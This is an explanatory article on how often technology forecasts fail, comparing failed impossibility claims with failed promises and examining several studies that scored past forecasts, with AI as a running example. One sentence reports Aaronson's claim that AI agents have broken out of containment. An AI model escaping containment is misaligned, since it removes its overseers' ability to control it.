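# How often "it can't be done" and "it's coming soon" turn out wrong in technology forecasting

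## The two kinds of prediction and why their failure rates matter

Technology forecasters go wrong in two familiar ways. They say a technology is impossible and somebody builds it, or they say it is coming soon and it doesn't arrive. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had done most to uncover the structure of the atom, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Nine years later, physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who chaired a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, but nobody had done so by 1975. *Fifty years in fusion and the way forward* (Jacquinot, 2009) recounts both episodes. As of September 2026, no fusion experiment has produced more electricity than its facility consumes, according to nuclear-news'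 *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026).

People now bring up both kinds of mistake in arguments about artificial intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, borrowed Rutherford's word for the title of *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He pointed out that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction the day after Rutherford spoke, so an authority may call something impossible only hours before someone has the decisive idea. He added that this doesn't prove AI will be the end of the world. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, computer scientists like him said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems. Both have since happened, and he has little patience with sceptics who now insist that nobody ever denied they would.

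AI's doubters also have a list of failed predictions. Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* (2021) goes through decades of announcements, including one from 1970 that put a machine with average human intelligence three to eight years away. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) describes making such promises himself. In the 1990s, he and his colleagues in speech technology thought natural conversation with machines was "a few years away", and they kept saying so every year for decades. Reaching that goal took nearly thirty more years and a completely different technology. He considers today's language models a remarkable achievement, but he hears the same overconfidence in much of what people say about them.

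Enthusiasts and doubters both look at how a set of past predictions turned out and expect predictions about AI to turn out the same way. The set of past cases is called a *reference class*, and the share of those cases that turned out a given way is the *base rate*. Much of their disagreement is over whether AI belongs in the reference class with flight and atomic energy or the one with fusion.

An *impossibility claim*, or denial for short, is a confident statement that nobody can build a technology, or that nobody will build it for a long time or ever. LessWrong's *AGI skepticism* quotes a mild one from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work. He wrote that it might happen someday, but he doubted it would in "the next couple of centuries". The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepts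 that AGI is possible in principle but thinks it is much further off than other commentators do, so he disputes their dates without making an impossibility claim. A *promise* is a confident statement that a technology will arrive, usually soon or by a date, whether or not the speaker is the one building it.

Most of these arguments concern forecasts of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Defining it by its effects helps because AGI has no settled meaning. Hanna and Bender (2025), who are hostile to the idea of AGI, note in *The Myth of AGI* that OpenAI's charter defines it by performance at "economically valuable work", while Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no one-sentence definition. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning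 has since shifted.

### Four outcomes

Cross the two kinds of prediction with what happened afterwards and there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Verdict on the prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denied and never built | Correct denial | Perpetual-motion machines |
| Denied and built | Failed denial | Atomic energy, after Rutherford's "moonshine" |
| Promised and built on time | Kept promise | The Moon landing of 1969, which President Kennedy had promised for before 1970 |
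| Promised and late or never built | Failed promise | Controlled fusion, which Bhabha expected by 1975 |

The failure rate of denials is then

failed denials ÷ (failed denials + correct denials)

and the failure rate of promises is

failed promises ÷ (failed promises + kept promises).

A collection of failed denials can't show how often denials fail, because it leaves out the ones that held. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writer has collected twenty famous denials that failed. If experts of the same period also made five denials that held, the failure rate is 20 out of 25, or 80%. If they made 180 that held, it is 20 out of 200, or 10%. Finding the real rate requires counting the correct denials, which a collector of anecdotes has no reason to look for. Counting only the cases that people preserved or remembered is an error called *survivorship bias*. It can distort the record of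 promises in the same way, if kept promises are duller to retell than broken ones.

Fusion offers a good example of how a cautious, correct denial gets forgotten because it leaves no anecdote behind. In 1958, three years after Bhabha's speech, the physicist Edward Teller told the second Geneva conference that technical difficulties were likely to make fusion energy very costly, and that its economic use might not be possible before the end of the century. His hedging makes this a weak denial, but it gave a date and proved correct. Jacquinot quotes both Teller and Bhabha, but Bhabha's forecast makes a much better story. Scientific American reported it in October 1955 as one of the major surprises of the conference. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, a journalist at the next conference asked Bhabha how long the work would now take, and he answered, "Twenty minus two".

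Denials and promises can both fail often, so a high failure rate for one doesn't imply a low rate for the other. In nuclear physics, both the great denial and the great promise failed. In speech recognition, the promises failed for decades before the technology came. Failed denials are mostly evidence about *whether* people will ever build a technology, while failed promises are mostly evidence about *when*. A person could consistently accept everything Russell draws from Rutherford and Pieraccini from his own career, and conclude that transformative AI is coming but later than its builders say. However, they would need actual failure rates to estimate the probability that it will arrive in a particular decade.

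### Clarke's law

The most influential statement about mistaken claims that something is impossible is Clarke's first law, from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Clarke wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist is "almost certainly right" when he states that something is possible, and "very probably wrong" when he states that it is impossible. He joked that in physics, mathematics and astronautics "elderly" means over thirty.

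Clarke sorted the failures into two classes. The first is the *failure of nerve*, in which the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see, or will not accept, where they lead. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints the chapter in which Clarke describes it. One of Clarke's examples is the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would need a take-off weight of a million tons to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the correct figure at about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he had chosen a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel overcoming gravity. Robert Goddard and others had published better results years before.

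The *failure of imagination* is more forgivable. The forecaster reasons correctly from the available facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints this second chapter. Its main cases are Rutherford, who did not know of uranium fission, and the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that we could never learn what the stars are made of. The invention of the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements by their light, proved Comte wrong.

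When someone claims that a technology is impossible, a careful reader can catch a failure of nerve by checking the claim's assumptions against published work. This check can't catch a failure of imagination, because nobody knows the fact that would expose it. Clarke concluded that no picture of the future can be valid if it ignores such breakthroughs. His warning is fair, but it is little help in judging particular cases because it applies equally to every machine that nobody has built, including those that nobody ever will.

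Clarke wrote that failure of nerve "seems to be the more common", but he did not count cases of either class. He chose his examples because they were failures. He does mention a correct denial when he contrasts the electric light bulb with a "wild-and-woolly dream like perpetual motion", but he takes it for granted. His examples establish that eminent people have made confident denials that failed, sometimes within a few years. "Very probably wrong" is a claim about a rate, and he offered no evidence for it. Isaac Asimov added a corollary in 1977, also without counting cases. He proposed that when the lay public rallies with great fervour round an idea that the elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right after all.

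The other half of Clarke's law, about claims that something is possible, is safer than it looks because such claims have no deadline and almost nothing could refute them. Bhabha was 45 in 1955, which made him an elderly physicist by Clarke's joking definition. He may well have been right that controlled fusion is possible, but he was wrong that it would come within twenty years. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) half-jokingly applies this half of the law to AI, arguing that Clarke would have us listen to Russell because he is distinguished and holds that superintelligent AI is possible. Even if we accept that, we learn nothing about when it will arrive.

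Clarke also records an early dispute over a reference class. In 1935 P. E. Cleator, founder of the British Interplanetary Society, reminded readers of his book on rockets that people had once thought flight impossible too. The reviewer for *Nature* replied that such an analogy "may be misleading", and that he believed this one was. He was wrong about rockets but right that such analogies can mislead, because a promoter of perpetual motion could make the same appeal.

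### Four grounds for saying "impossible"

One way to do better than Clarke's law is to ask why someone thinks a technology is impossible. There are four usual reasons, and some are much stronger than others.

A mathematical proof is the firmest basis for saying that something can't be done. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually halt. A claim based on a proof is wrong only if the proof has a flaw or doesn't cover the case in question. In practice, the danger is that people mistake a conjecture for a theorem. The exponential time hypothesis is a conjecture that, for certain logic puzzles, the running time of any algorithm must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Computer scientists had derived many other limits from it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models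 had disproved it, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

Some denials rest on physical law. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, and that denial has stood for as long as the law has. But many denials that sound like physics contain a premise about method. Rutherford's team, for example, had fired deuterium nuclei at a deuterium target and made some of them fuse. Each fusion released a good deal of energy, but so few nuclei fused that the process ran at a loss. That limit applied to firing particles at a target, but not to a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits sets off others. The astronomer Simon Newcomb stated his premise openly in his celebrated case against the aeroplane, arguing that no combination of "known" substances, machinery and forces would be enough.

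A claim that something can't be done because of an engineering obstacle can be accurate when made and go out of date as technology improves. Charles Babbage never finished his analytical engine, a mechanical computer, because nobody in his day could cut cogs and gears precisely enough. A dozen years after his death in 1871, his biographer wrote that the machine would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility forever. By the 1940s, engineers were building computers on Babbage's principles with electronics, so the quality of cogs no longer mattered.

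The last ground is cost, or lack of demand. Teller's forecast about fusion was of this kind. Another example comes from a story Clarke liked to tell, in which the British Post Office's chief engineer said that the Americans might need the telephone but Britain had plenty of messenger boys. Clarke called this a failure of imagination, though it hardly fits his definition, since the engineer was missing no scientific fact. He misjudged what people would do with the telephone once they had it. Neither of Clarke's two classes covers this kind of error well, and his general conclusion hides it. He wrote that anything theoretically possible will be achieved "if it is desired greatly enough". No unbuilt machine could count against that claim, because one can always answer that people did not want it enough.

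Some predictions that a technology can't be built are made without any argument. A 2016 report from AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, stated that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), searched the report for an argument to support this and found none.

### Three strengths of promise

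Promises vary in how easily they can fail. The weakest is that something will happen "some day". Clarke made one that no observation could ever show to be wrong when he wrote, in an article of about 1970, that contact with intelligent extraterrestrials might come tomorrow or in a thousand years, but that it will come one day.

Saying that a technology is coming "soon" sounds confident but commits the forecaster to little. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, announced that AGI was coming "very, very soon", a remark that Hanna and Bender quote at the top of their essay. He named no year, so people can disagree indefinitely about whether he was wrong. A forecaster can also keep repeating the prediction as time passes, as Pieraccini and his colleagues did with "a few years away". *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) found some evidence that forecasters tended to put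 AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they made the forecast.

A promise can clearly fail only if it has a stated date. Bhabha deserves some credit for his "twenty minus two", since he let his deadline come closer as the years went by. Clarke also gave a date, writing in that same article that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001. Fusion companies are giving dates now. *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Helion Energy and TAE Technologies all say they will deliver commercial plants by the early 2030s. Helion plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). Nobody can enter these promises in the table until those years arrive.

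## How a prediction comes to be counted as failed

A single working machine refutes the claim that nobody will ever build one, but waiting can never confirm the claim, because somebody might still build one next year. Anyone can check a promise of a technology "within ten years" once the ten years are up, and the promise has failed even if the technology arrives in the eleventh. Denials and promises therefore accumulate failures at different speeds, even when the people making them are equally ignorant.

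An invented example shows how large the effect is. Suppose there are 1,000 technologies that nobody has built, and each has a 1% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. One group of experts promises every one of them within ten years. Another group says that none of them will ever arrive. The chance that a particular technology has arrived after n years is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

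and the two groups' records look like this:

| Years since the predictions | Technologies that have arrived | "Within ten years" has failed | "Never" has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 395 | 90.4% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 634 | 90.4% | 63.4% |

A failure rate can't be interpreted without knowing the *scoring window*, the span of time within which an event must happen for a forecast to count as right. For example, if the chance of each technology on a list arriving stays the same over time, and no forecaster knows anything useful, those who said "it's coming soon" can have a terrible record after ten years, while those who said "it can't be done" have a very good one. After a century, the second group can turn out to have been wrong about most of the list.

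Scorers also have to decide how to count late arrivals. Of the 904 technologies that miss the ten-year deadline, 299 arrive during the next forty years. A lenient scorer who counted those as successes would put the promisers' failure rate in year fifty at about 60% instead of 90%. The deniers' failure rate in that year is about 40%. The two rates add up to 100% because, over the same window, a promise fails exactly when the matching denial holds. Both kinds of prediction can fail most of the time only if they are about different technologies or are scored over different windows.

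Real technologies don't all have the same chance of arriving, and some will never exist. If half of the 1,000 were impossible, like perpetual motion machines, the ten-year promises would fail 95% of the time. Predictions of "never" would have failed about 32% of the time after a century, and their failure rate could not pass 50% however long we waited.

Repeated forecasts are also hard to count. According to *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020), the economist Paul Samuelson published a graph in 1961 that showed the Soviet economy overtaking the American one, and he kept moving the date later in new editions of his textbook. By 1980 he put it between 2002 and 2012. A scorer could count this as one failure or as one for every edition.

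The failure rate depends on whether we count statements or people. Suppose a technology arrives in December 1999, and one person has promised it "within ten years" every January since 1950. The first forty promises were wrong and the last ten were right, so the failure rate is 80%. If another person said "never" every January over the same period, all fifty denials failed in December 1999. Counting people instead gives one denier who was wrong, and one promiser who was wrong for forty years and then right.

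### Early, late and on time

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) scored forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 reports by bodies such as NASA and the United Nations. Mullins's team counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 counted as a success if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the team used that range as the window.

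Under this rule, a prediction can come true late and still count as a success. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a forecast by a panel of experts that scientists would make primitive artificial life in the laboratory by 2000. The J. Craig Venter Institute made the first self-replicating synthetic cell in 2010, ten years late. The rule allows a delay of almost eleven years for a forecast made 36 years ahead, so this one counted as a success.

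A forecast can count as failed because the technology arrived too early. RAND's panel also expected ion engines, which propel spacecraft with electrically charged particles, to become available in 1984. The Soviet Union first tested them in orbit in 1972, six years before the window opened, so Mullins marked the forecast wrong.

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he criticises the team for reading every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, although many forecasters meant only that it would be true in a certain year. In 1975, for example, NASA forecast which antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the team recorded an error of 13 years.

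The rule fits negative forecasts even less well. According to the study's appendix, the data contain none, but the spreadsheet includes one from 1977, which said that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. The team marked it correct with an error of zero years, although "not by 2000" gives no arrival date from which to measure an error. RAND's panel had predicted that controlled fusion would be a source of energy by that same year, so the outcome that made the 1977 forecast correct made RAND's wrong.

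Because the window is a percentage of the horizon, distant forecasts are easier to get right. To find out how well a random guesser would do, Mullins assumed that each event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. The width of the window in years is

1 + 2 × horizon × allowance

so a ten-year forecast with a 30% allowance has a window of seven years, and a guess succeeds 7 times in 59, or 12% of the time. A thirty-year forecast has a window of 19 years, and a guess succeeds 32% of the time. Averaged over horizons from 1 to 36 years, the figure is 21%. It would be 1.6% if the event had to happen in the exact year, and 60% with an allowance of 100%.

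Muehlhauser doesn't find this benchmark convincing. One weakness is that it assumes every event happens within the 59 years. In the hypothetical world of 1% a year, where many technologies take much longer, the same guesses would succeed only 6% of the time at ten years and 14% at thirty.

### What has to happen

A scorer must also decide what counts as the technology having arrived. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because engineers had built some by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 did not. Enthusiasts and sceptics can both exploit this difference, by pointing either to the prototypes or to the absence of flying cars from everyday use.

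Forecasts often don't say whether a technology has to work well or only exist. RAND's panel predicted that translating machines would improve worldwide communication by 1984. Machines for particular languages existed by then, but they were of limited use. Mullins's team dated the arrival to 2009, when Google Translate could handle more than 40 languages, which made the forecast wrong by 25 years. The panel also predicted that regional weather control would be past the experimental stage by 2000. The team found a rain-making programme that had been running in Texas since 1971 and decided that a programme need not work to count as operational. They therefore accepted that weather control had arrived, but marked the forecast wrong because it had arrived too early.

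Near misses are also hard to classify. If someone predicts that solar cells will reach 40% efficiency by 2005 and they reach 36%, Mullins records the forecast as partly realised. But this grade has little effect on the success rates, which depend on dates. A 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%. Open Philanthropy considers the forecast nearly correct, but Mullins's team counted it as a failure because the figure had already reached 55% in 1985.

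The team also had to decide how to interpret everyday words. They read "soon" as one to five years, so Masayoshi Son's "very, very soon" of January 2025 would have until 2030 to come true. They treated "likely" as a prediction that the thing would happen, and they excluded forecasts that said only "may" or "could". They would probably also have excluded Teller's correct forecast about fusion, which he hedged with "might". Their strangest choice was to read "X years away" as a prediction that the thing would not happen before then. Pieraccini's "a few years away" would therefore count as a negative forecast.

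These are defensible ways to score hundreds of forecasts consistently. But they change whether some forecasts count as failed, and a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell how many.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser hoped to learn how much to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that people can learn little about this from past forecasting exercises, and gave seven reasons.

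Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. RAND's panel predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether this would include a machine that did well only on IQ tests, or one that beat people at chess. Mullins's team took it to mean machines that could start and finish complex tasks without being told to, and found that none existed as of 2018. If the team had chosen chess as the test, the forecast would have been right, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

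For contrast, Open Philanthropy quotes a precise forecast from 1972: "The CO2 concentration will reach 380 ppm by the year 2000." Its meaning is clear, but whether it counts as failed still depends on the scoring rule. Mullins counted it as a success, even though the concentration was about 370 ppm in 2000 and did not reach 380 until about 2006.

Sometimes a forecast is clear but the facts needed to check it are missing. A 1980 US government report predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Mullins's team found two sets of United Nations figures, neither for 2000 itself, and estimated from the trends that the true number was about 314 or 296. Across the study, they managed to check only 435 of 761 usable forecasts.

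Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Being right half the time is a poor record for someone who claimed to be 90% sure but a good one for someone who claimed to be 50% sure. A forecaster can also be right often by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will grow. There is usually no baseline to show how hard the forecasts were, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a simple extension of the trend.

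The fifth reason is that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them. Rodney Brooks is an exception. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050, and a year later he scored them himself in *predictions scorecard* (2019). He said he would try to score them again every year for 32 years.

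Muehlhauser's other two reasons are about what anyone could conclude from a good set of scores. Hardly any studies were designed to show why some forecasts did better than others. It is also hard to know whether past forecasters were doing the same kind of thing as today's forecasters, who have different questions and better training.

Vagueness and the lack of a baseline are the biggest problems in measuring a failure rate. The rate can be low because a generous scorer chose convenient definitions or because a cautious forecaster chose easy subjects, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

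### Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* has been scored twice, by different methods. It lists 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the list once the century was over. The panel found fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, puts the share at about 45% and describes the method. Eight experts with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently gave each forecast a mark from 1 to 5:

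1. "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", for a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not Yet", for something that might still happen
4. "Oops", for a prediction that was just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

A forecast was accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower.

The highest-rated predictions were cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to the home, and lasers. Human hibernation and digging and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest rated.

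Averaging these marks can give odd results. If seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, although seven of the eight think it came true. If four say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and the forecast passes, although half the judges think it has not happened. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such marks is technically improper but guesses that it made little difference to the overall result. A bigger problem is that the judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed about satellite broadcasts and disagreed most about items such as new techniques for keeping fit.

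Accuracy also varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups and found that about 80% of those in computing and communication were correct, while every other group scored below about 50%. He attributes the difference to computing and communication equipment already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which let Kahn and Wiener extend a trend that later continued. That is plausible, but he proposed it after the outcomes were known, and one book can't show whether a forecaster could have picked out the reliable trends beforehand.

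It is also unclear how badly Kahn and Wiener did by their own standards. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each of their 100 innovations a great likelihood of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers a mild reading, in which "great likelihood" meant something like 65 to 90%. He prefers a harsher one, in which they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true, because they listed the possibilities they thought less likely separately. They were overconfident on either reading. They also wrote, however, that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future.

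Mullins scored the same book and counted 12 successes among 32 checkable forecasts, or 37.5%. Mullins and Albright scored different sets of forecasts, so the rough similarity between their results does not show that they agree. Albright scored the list of 100 on pages 51 to 55. Mullins's forecasts come largely from pages 96 to 207, and most are figures for population, work and income.

| | Albright | Mullins |
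|---|---|---|
| Forecasts scored | The list of 100 innovations | 32 statements, mostly social and economic figures |
| Who decided | Eight experts, using their own judgement | Researchers, using published data |
| When it had to happen | By the end of the century | From 1990 to 2010, for a forecast dated 2000 |
| If it happened earlier | Right | Wrong |
| Result | About 45% right | 37.5% right |

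For at least seven of the 20 forecasts that Mullins's team counted as failures, the world reached the predicted level before 1990. Kahn and Wiener, for example, expected the female participation rate in the American workforce to be 42% in 2000, but it reached that level in 1968, the year after their book came out. Counting that forecast as failed was fair, since the rate in 2000 was far higher. But Kahn and Wiener also predicted that senility would decline "before the year 2000". Mullins's team found that it had declined by 1988, and marked the forecast wrong because 1988 was two years too early.

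The window was more generous on the late side. Kahn and Wiener expected armed forces to be using holograms for satellite reconnaissance in 2000. In 2010 a company was selling holographic maps to military customers. The team assumed that these maps showed satellite images and counted the prediction as a success, since 2010 was just within the window.

With only 32 forecasts, chance alone could also explain the gap between the two results. If the 32 were a random sample of all the forecasts in the book, 12 successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 23% to 55%.

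Kahn and Wiener gave their list of 100 a range of dates, the last third of the twentieth century. Mullins accepted anything that happened within a stated range, so early arrivals would have counted in the list's favour if Mullins had scored it. "Before the year 2000" means almost the same as that range, but the team read it as a prediction for 2000 itself.

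## How often promised technologies arrived

About 40% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were right in both scorings. Success rates for other *complete lists* (sets of forecasts written down before the outcomes were known and later scored as a whole) range from 12% to 88%. Much of that range has little to do with skill, because scorers counted very different things as success and some forecasters chose much easier subjects than others.

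### Arrival at any time

The largest list comes from Japan, which has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. In these *Delphi surveys*, experts answer the same questions in two or more rounds and see the group's earlier answers before each new round. They estimate when each "topic", such as an HIV vaccine, will arrive, and the median answer becomes the forecast year. The first five surveys, from 1971 to 1992, covered 4,320 topics, though many appeared in more than one survey.

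In late 2009, twelve panels of experts sorted topics from past foresight surveys into fully realised, partially realised and not realised (Yokoo 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*). About 70% were at least partially realised. The older the survey, the larger the share that had been fully realised, but the share not realised at all stayed near 30%. Extra time seems to have turned partial successes into full ones without helping the rest. Yokoo's explanation is that the remaining topics were either out of reach for decades or had stopped mattering.

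The panels counted a topic as realised even if it arrived late, so the 70% does not measure how often technologies arrived on time. A topic expected by 1980 counted if it arrived in 2005. The panels did not compare forecast years with actual ones, and they often couldn't say exactly when something had arrived. On the other hand, some topics from the 1992 survey were not yet due when the panels checked them in 2009.

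The panels were also generous with partial credit. In 1992 the experts expected artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought processes by 2017, and the panels judged that it had already partly arrived by 2009. They said the same of space tourism and a neurobiological explanation of human emotion.

Health, life science, security and the environment had high arrival rates if partial arrivals count, while information and communication technology had a high share of full arrivals. Arrival rates were low in energy and transport. Technologies that the experts expected soon were more likely to have arrived than those they expected later.

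When a topic had not arrived, the panels recorded why. Technical difficulty was the most common reason, and it accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures in medicine, including the HIV vaccine, which experts had expected by 2003. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction, space and the sea, and it held up deep-sea mining. Social problems held back the disposal of high-level nuclear waste. In communications, a rival technology often met the need first. Experts in 1992 thought that by 2004 almost every country would be on an international ISDN network, an early kind of digital telephone service, but another technology took its place. A few topics, including electronic newspapers broadcast by satellite, failed because not enough people wanted them.

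### Arrival on time

Mullins was much stricter. A forecast passed only if the event fell within the 30% window around its predicted date. Of the 128 technology forecasts the team could check, 47 (37%) passed.

The study also compared forecasting methods across all six of its subjects, which included population and the economy as well as technology. Expert judgement was right 10 times out of 61 (16%). Quantitative trend analysis, which extends a measured trend into the future, was right 38 times out of 80 (48%).

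This is weaker evidence against experts than it looks, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from one source, RAND's 1964 panel. All 38 successful trend forecasts came from three documents: a NASA study of space technology, a United Nations study of urban and rural populations, and a United Nations forecast for agriculture. Extending a population curve is easier than predicting when artificial life and weather control will arrive. We can't tell from these data how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the subject.

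Mullins concludes that every method did better than guessing, but this overstates the experts' performance. After the team removed a few extreme errors, the experts were right 17% of the time, compared with 21% for the study's hypothetical random guesser. The statistical test showed only that chance could explain such a small gap.

An earlier study from the same consultancy, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, including Mullins, 2013), applied the same window to about 300 technology forecasts. According to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), the forecasts' success rate was 38 to 39% for those of up to ten years but only 14% for longer ones.

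Mullins found no such decline. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But random guessing would have improved from 12% at ten years to 32% at thirty, so the forecasters clearly beat chance at ten years but only slightly at thirty.

The two studies also disagree about what experts are good at. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, and concluded that experts are best at predicting *whether* something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting *when*. In Mullins's data, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at any time, compared with 52 of 78 trend forecasts. Nearly all of those expert forecasts are RAND's, so the low rate may reflect one ambitious panel more than experts in general.

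### Prototypes and markets

Kott and Perconti also did their own assessment of 1990s forecasts of military technology in about 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a think-tank report, a US Army project and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average rating was 0.76.

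Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed, meaning that somebody, in any country, had built a system and shown in trials that it worked, had put it on sale, or was using it even experimentally. They did not require armies to have adopted it, because armies often wait for a war before they buy a new weapon. Forecasts also counted as correct if the technology arrived early. Kott and Perconti turned hedged statements, such as that a technology might be possible if research went well, into plain predictions. Mullins's team would have excluded many of those statements.

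Some forecasts on the list contradict each other. One writer said that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, and another predicted one on a flying gunship, so one of them was bound to be right.

The 38 statements about sensors, communications, command systems and cyberwarfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright had found the same advantage for computing and communication in Kahn and Wiener's list. Fye and colleagues found it for computers and robots, and the Japanese panels found many full arrivals in information technology. These lists have little else in common, so the pattern is probably real. But they all cover decades in which computer chips improved quickly and steadily, and the pattern might not hold when chips improve more slowly or less steadily.

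The lowest success rate comes from a list of technologies judged by their sales. In 2001, and every year from 2003, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's magazine, *Technology Review*, named ten technologies that it said would soon have a "profound impact on the economy". In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) looked up the market size of the 40 named up to 2005, mostly using sales for 2015. Seven, such as "enviromatics", were too vague to have a market. Of the other 33, only four (data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage) had sales above $10 billion, and 21 had sales below $1 billion.

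Funk could have applied a stricter test, since he searched for "big data" in place of data mining and "smart grid" in place of power grid control, and both were among the four successes. However, ten to fourteen years may be too short a wait. Natural language processing, which later produced today's chatbots, had a market of only $1 billion to $5 billion.

He also lists eight technologies that passed $10 billion by 2015 and that the magazine never named, including smartphones, cloud computing and social networking. He thinks the editors relied too much on university researchers, who look for scientific breakthroughs, when most of the big new markets came from cheaper electronics and faster internet connections. That explanation fits his eight cases well, but he chose them in hindsight, so they can't show that a forecaster who watched component prices would have done better.

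### Forecasts that expected little

The highest success rate, 15 out of 17, is for a group of forecasts that mostly did not promise a technology would arrive. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, revisited the forecasts of two panels of medical experts from 2001. The panels had estimated the probability that various innovations in Alzheimer's disease and heart disease would be in widespread use within 20 years. In 2017 and 2018, new panels that included some of the original experts judged 15 of the 17 forecasts to be close to correct or at least right in direction.

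The experts had given 12 of the 17 innovations a probability below 50%, and the judges rated all 12 of those forecasts correct or close to correct. A forecast that an innovation was unlikely counted as close to correct if the innovation had not arrived but researchers were still working on it. Of the five innovations that the experts had considered at least 50% likely, the judges passed three forecasts. The experts were wrong about the only forecast they had been 100% sure of, that magnetic resonance imaging would replace catheterization as the usual way of examining the heart's arteries.

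They may have been too hopeful even about Alzheimer's disease. They gave its five innovations probabilities of 30 or 40%, which add up to an expected 1.8 arrivals, but none had arrived when the judges met. If the five were independent and the probabilities were sound, the chance of that was

0.7² × 0.6³ ≈ 11%

which is low but proves little. The judges also named three innovations that the experts had missed, including a way of replacing heart valves through a catheter.

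### Why the rates are so far apart

| Forecasts | Number scored | Judges | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese experts, 1971–1992 | 4,320 | Twelve expert panels | Had at least partly arrived by 2009 | About 70% |
| Sixteen reports, 1964–2000 | 128 on technology | Researchers at a consultancy | Happened close to the forecast date | 37% |
| Earlier study by the same consultancy | About 300 | Researchers at the consultancy | Happened close to the forecast date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
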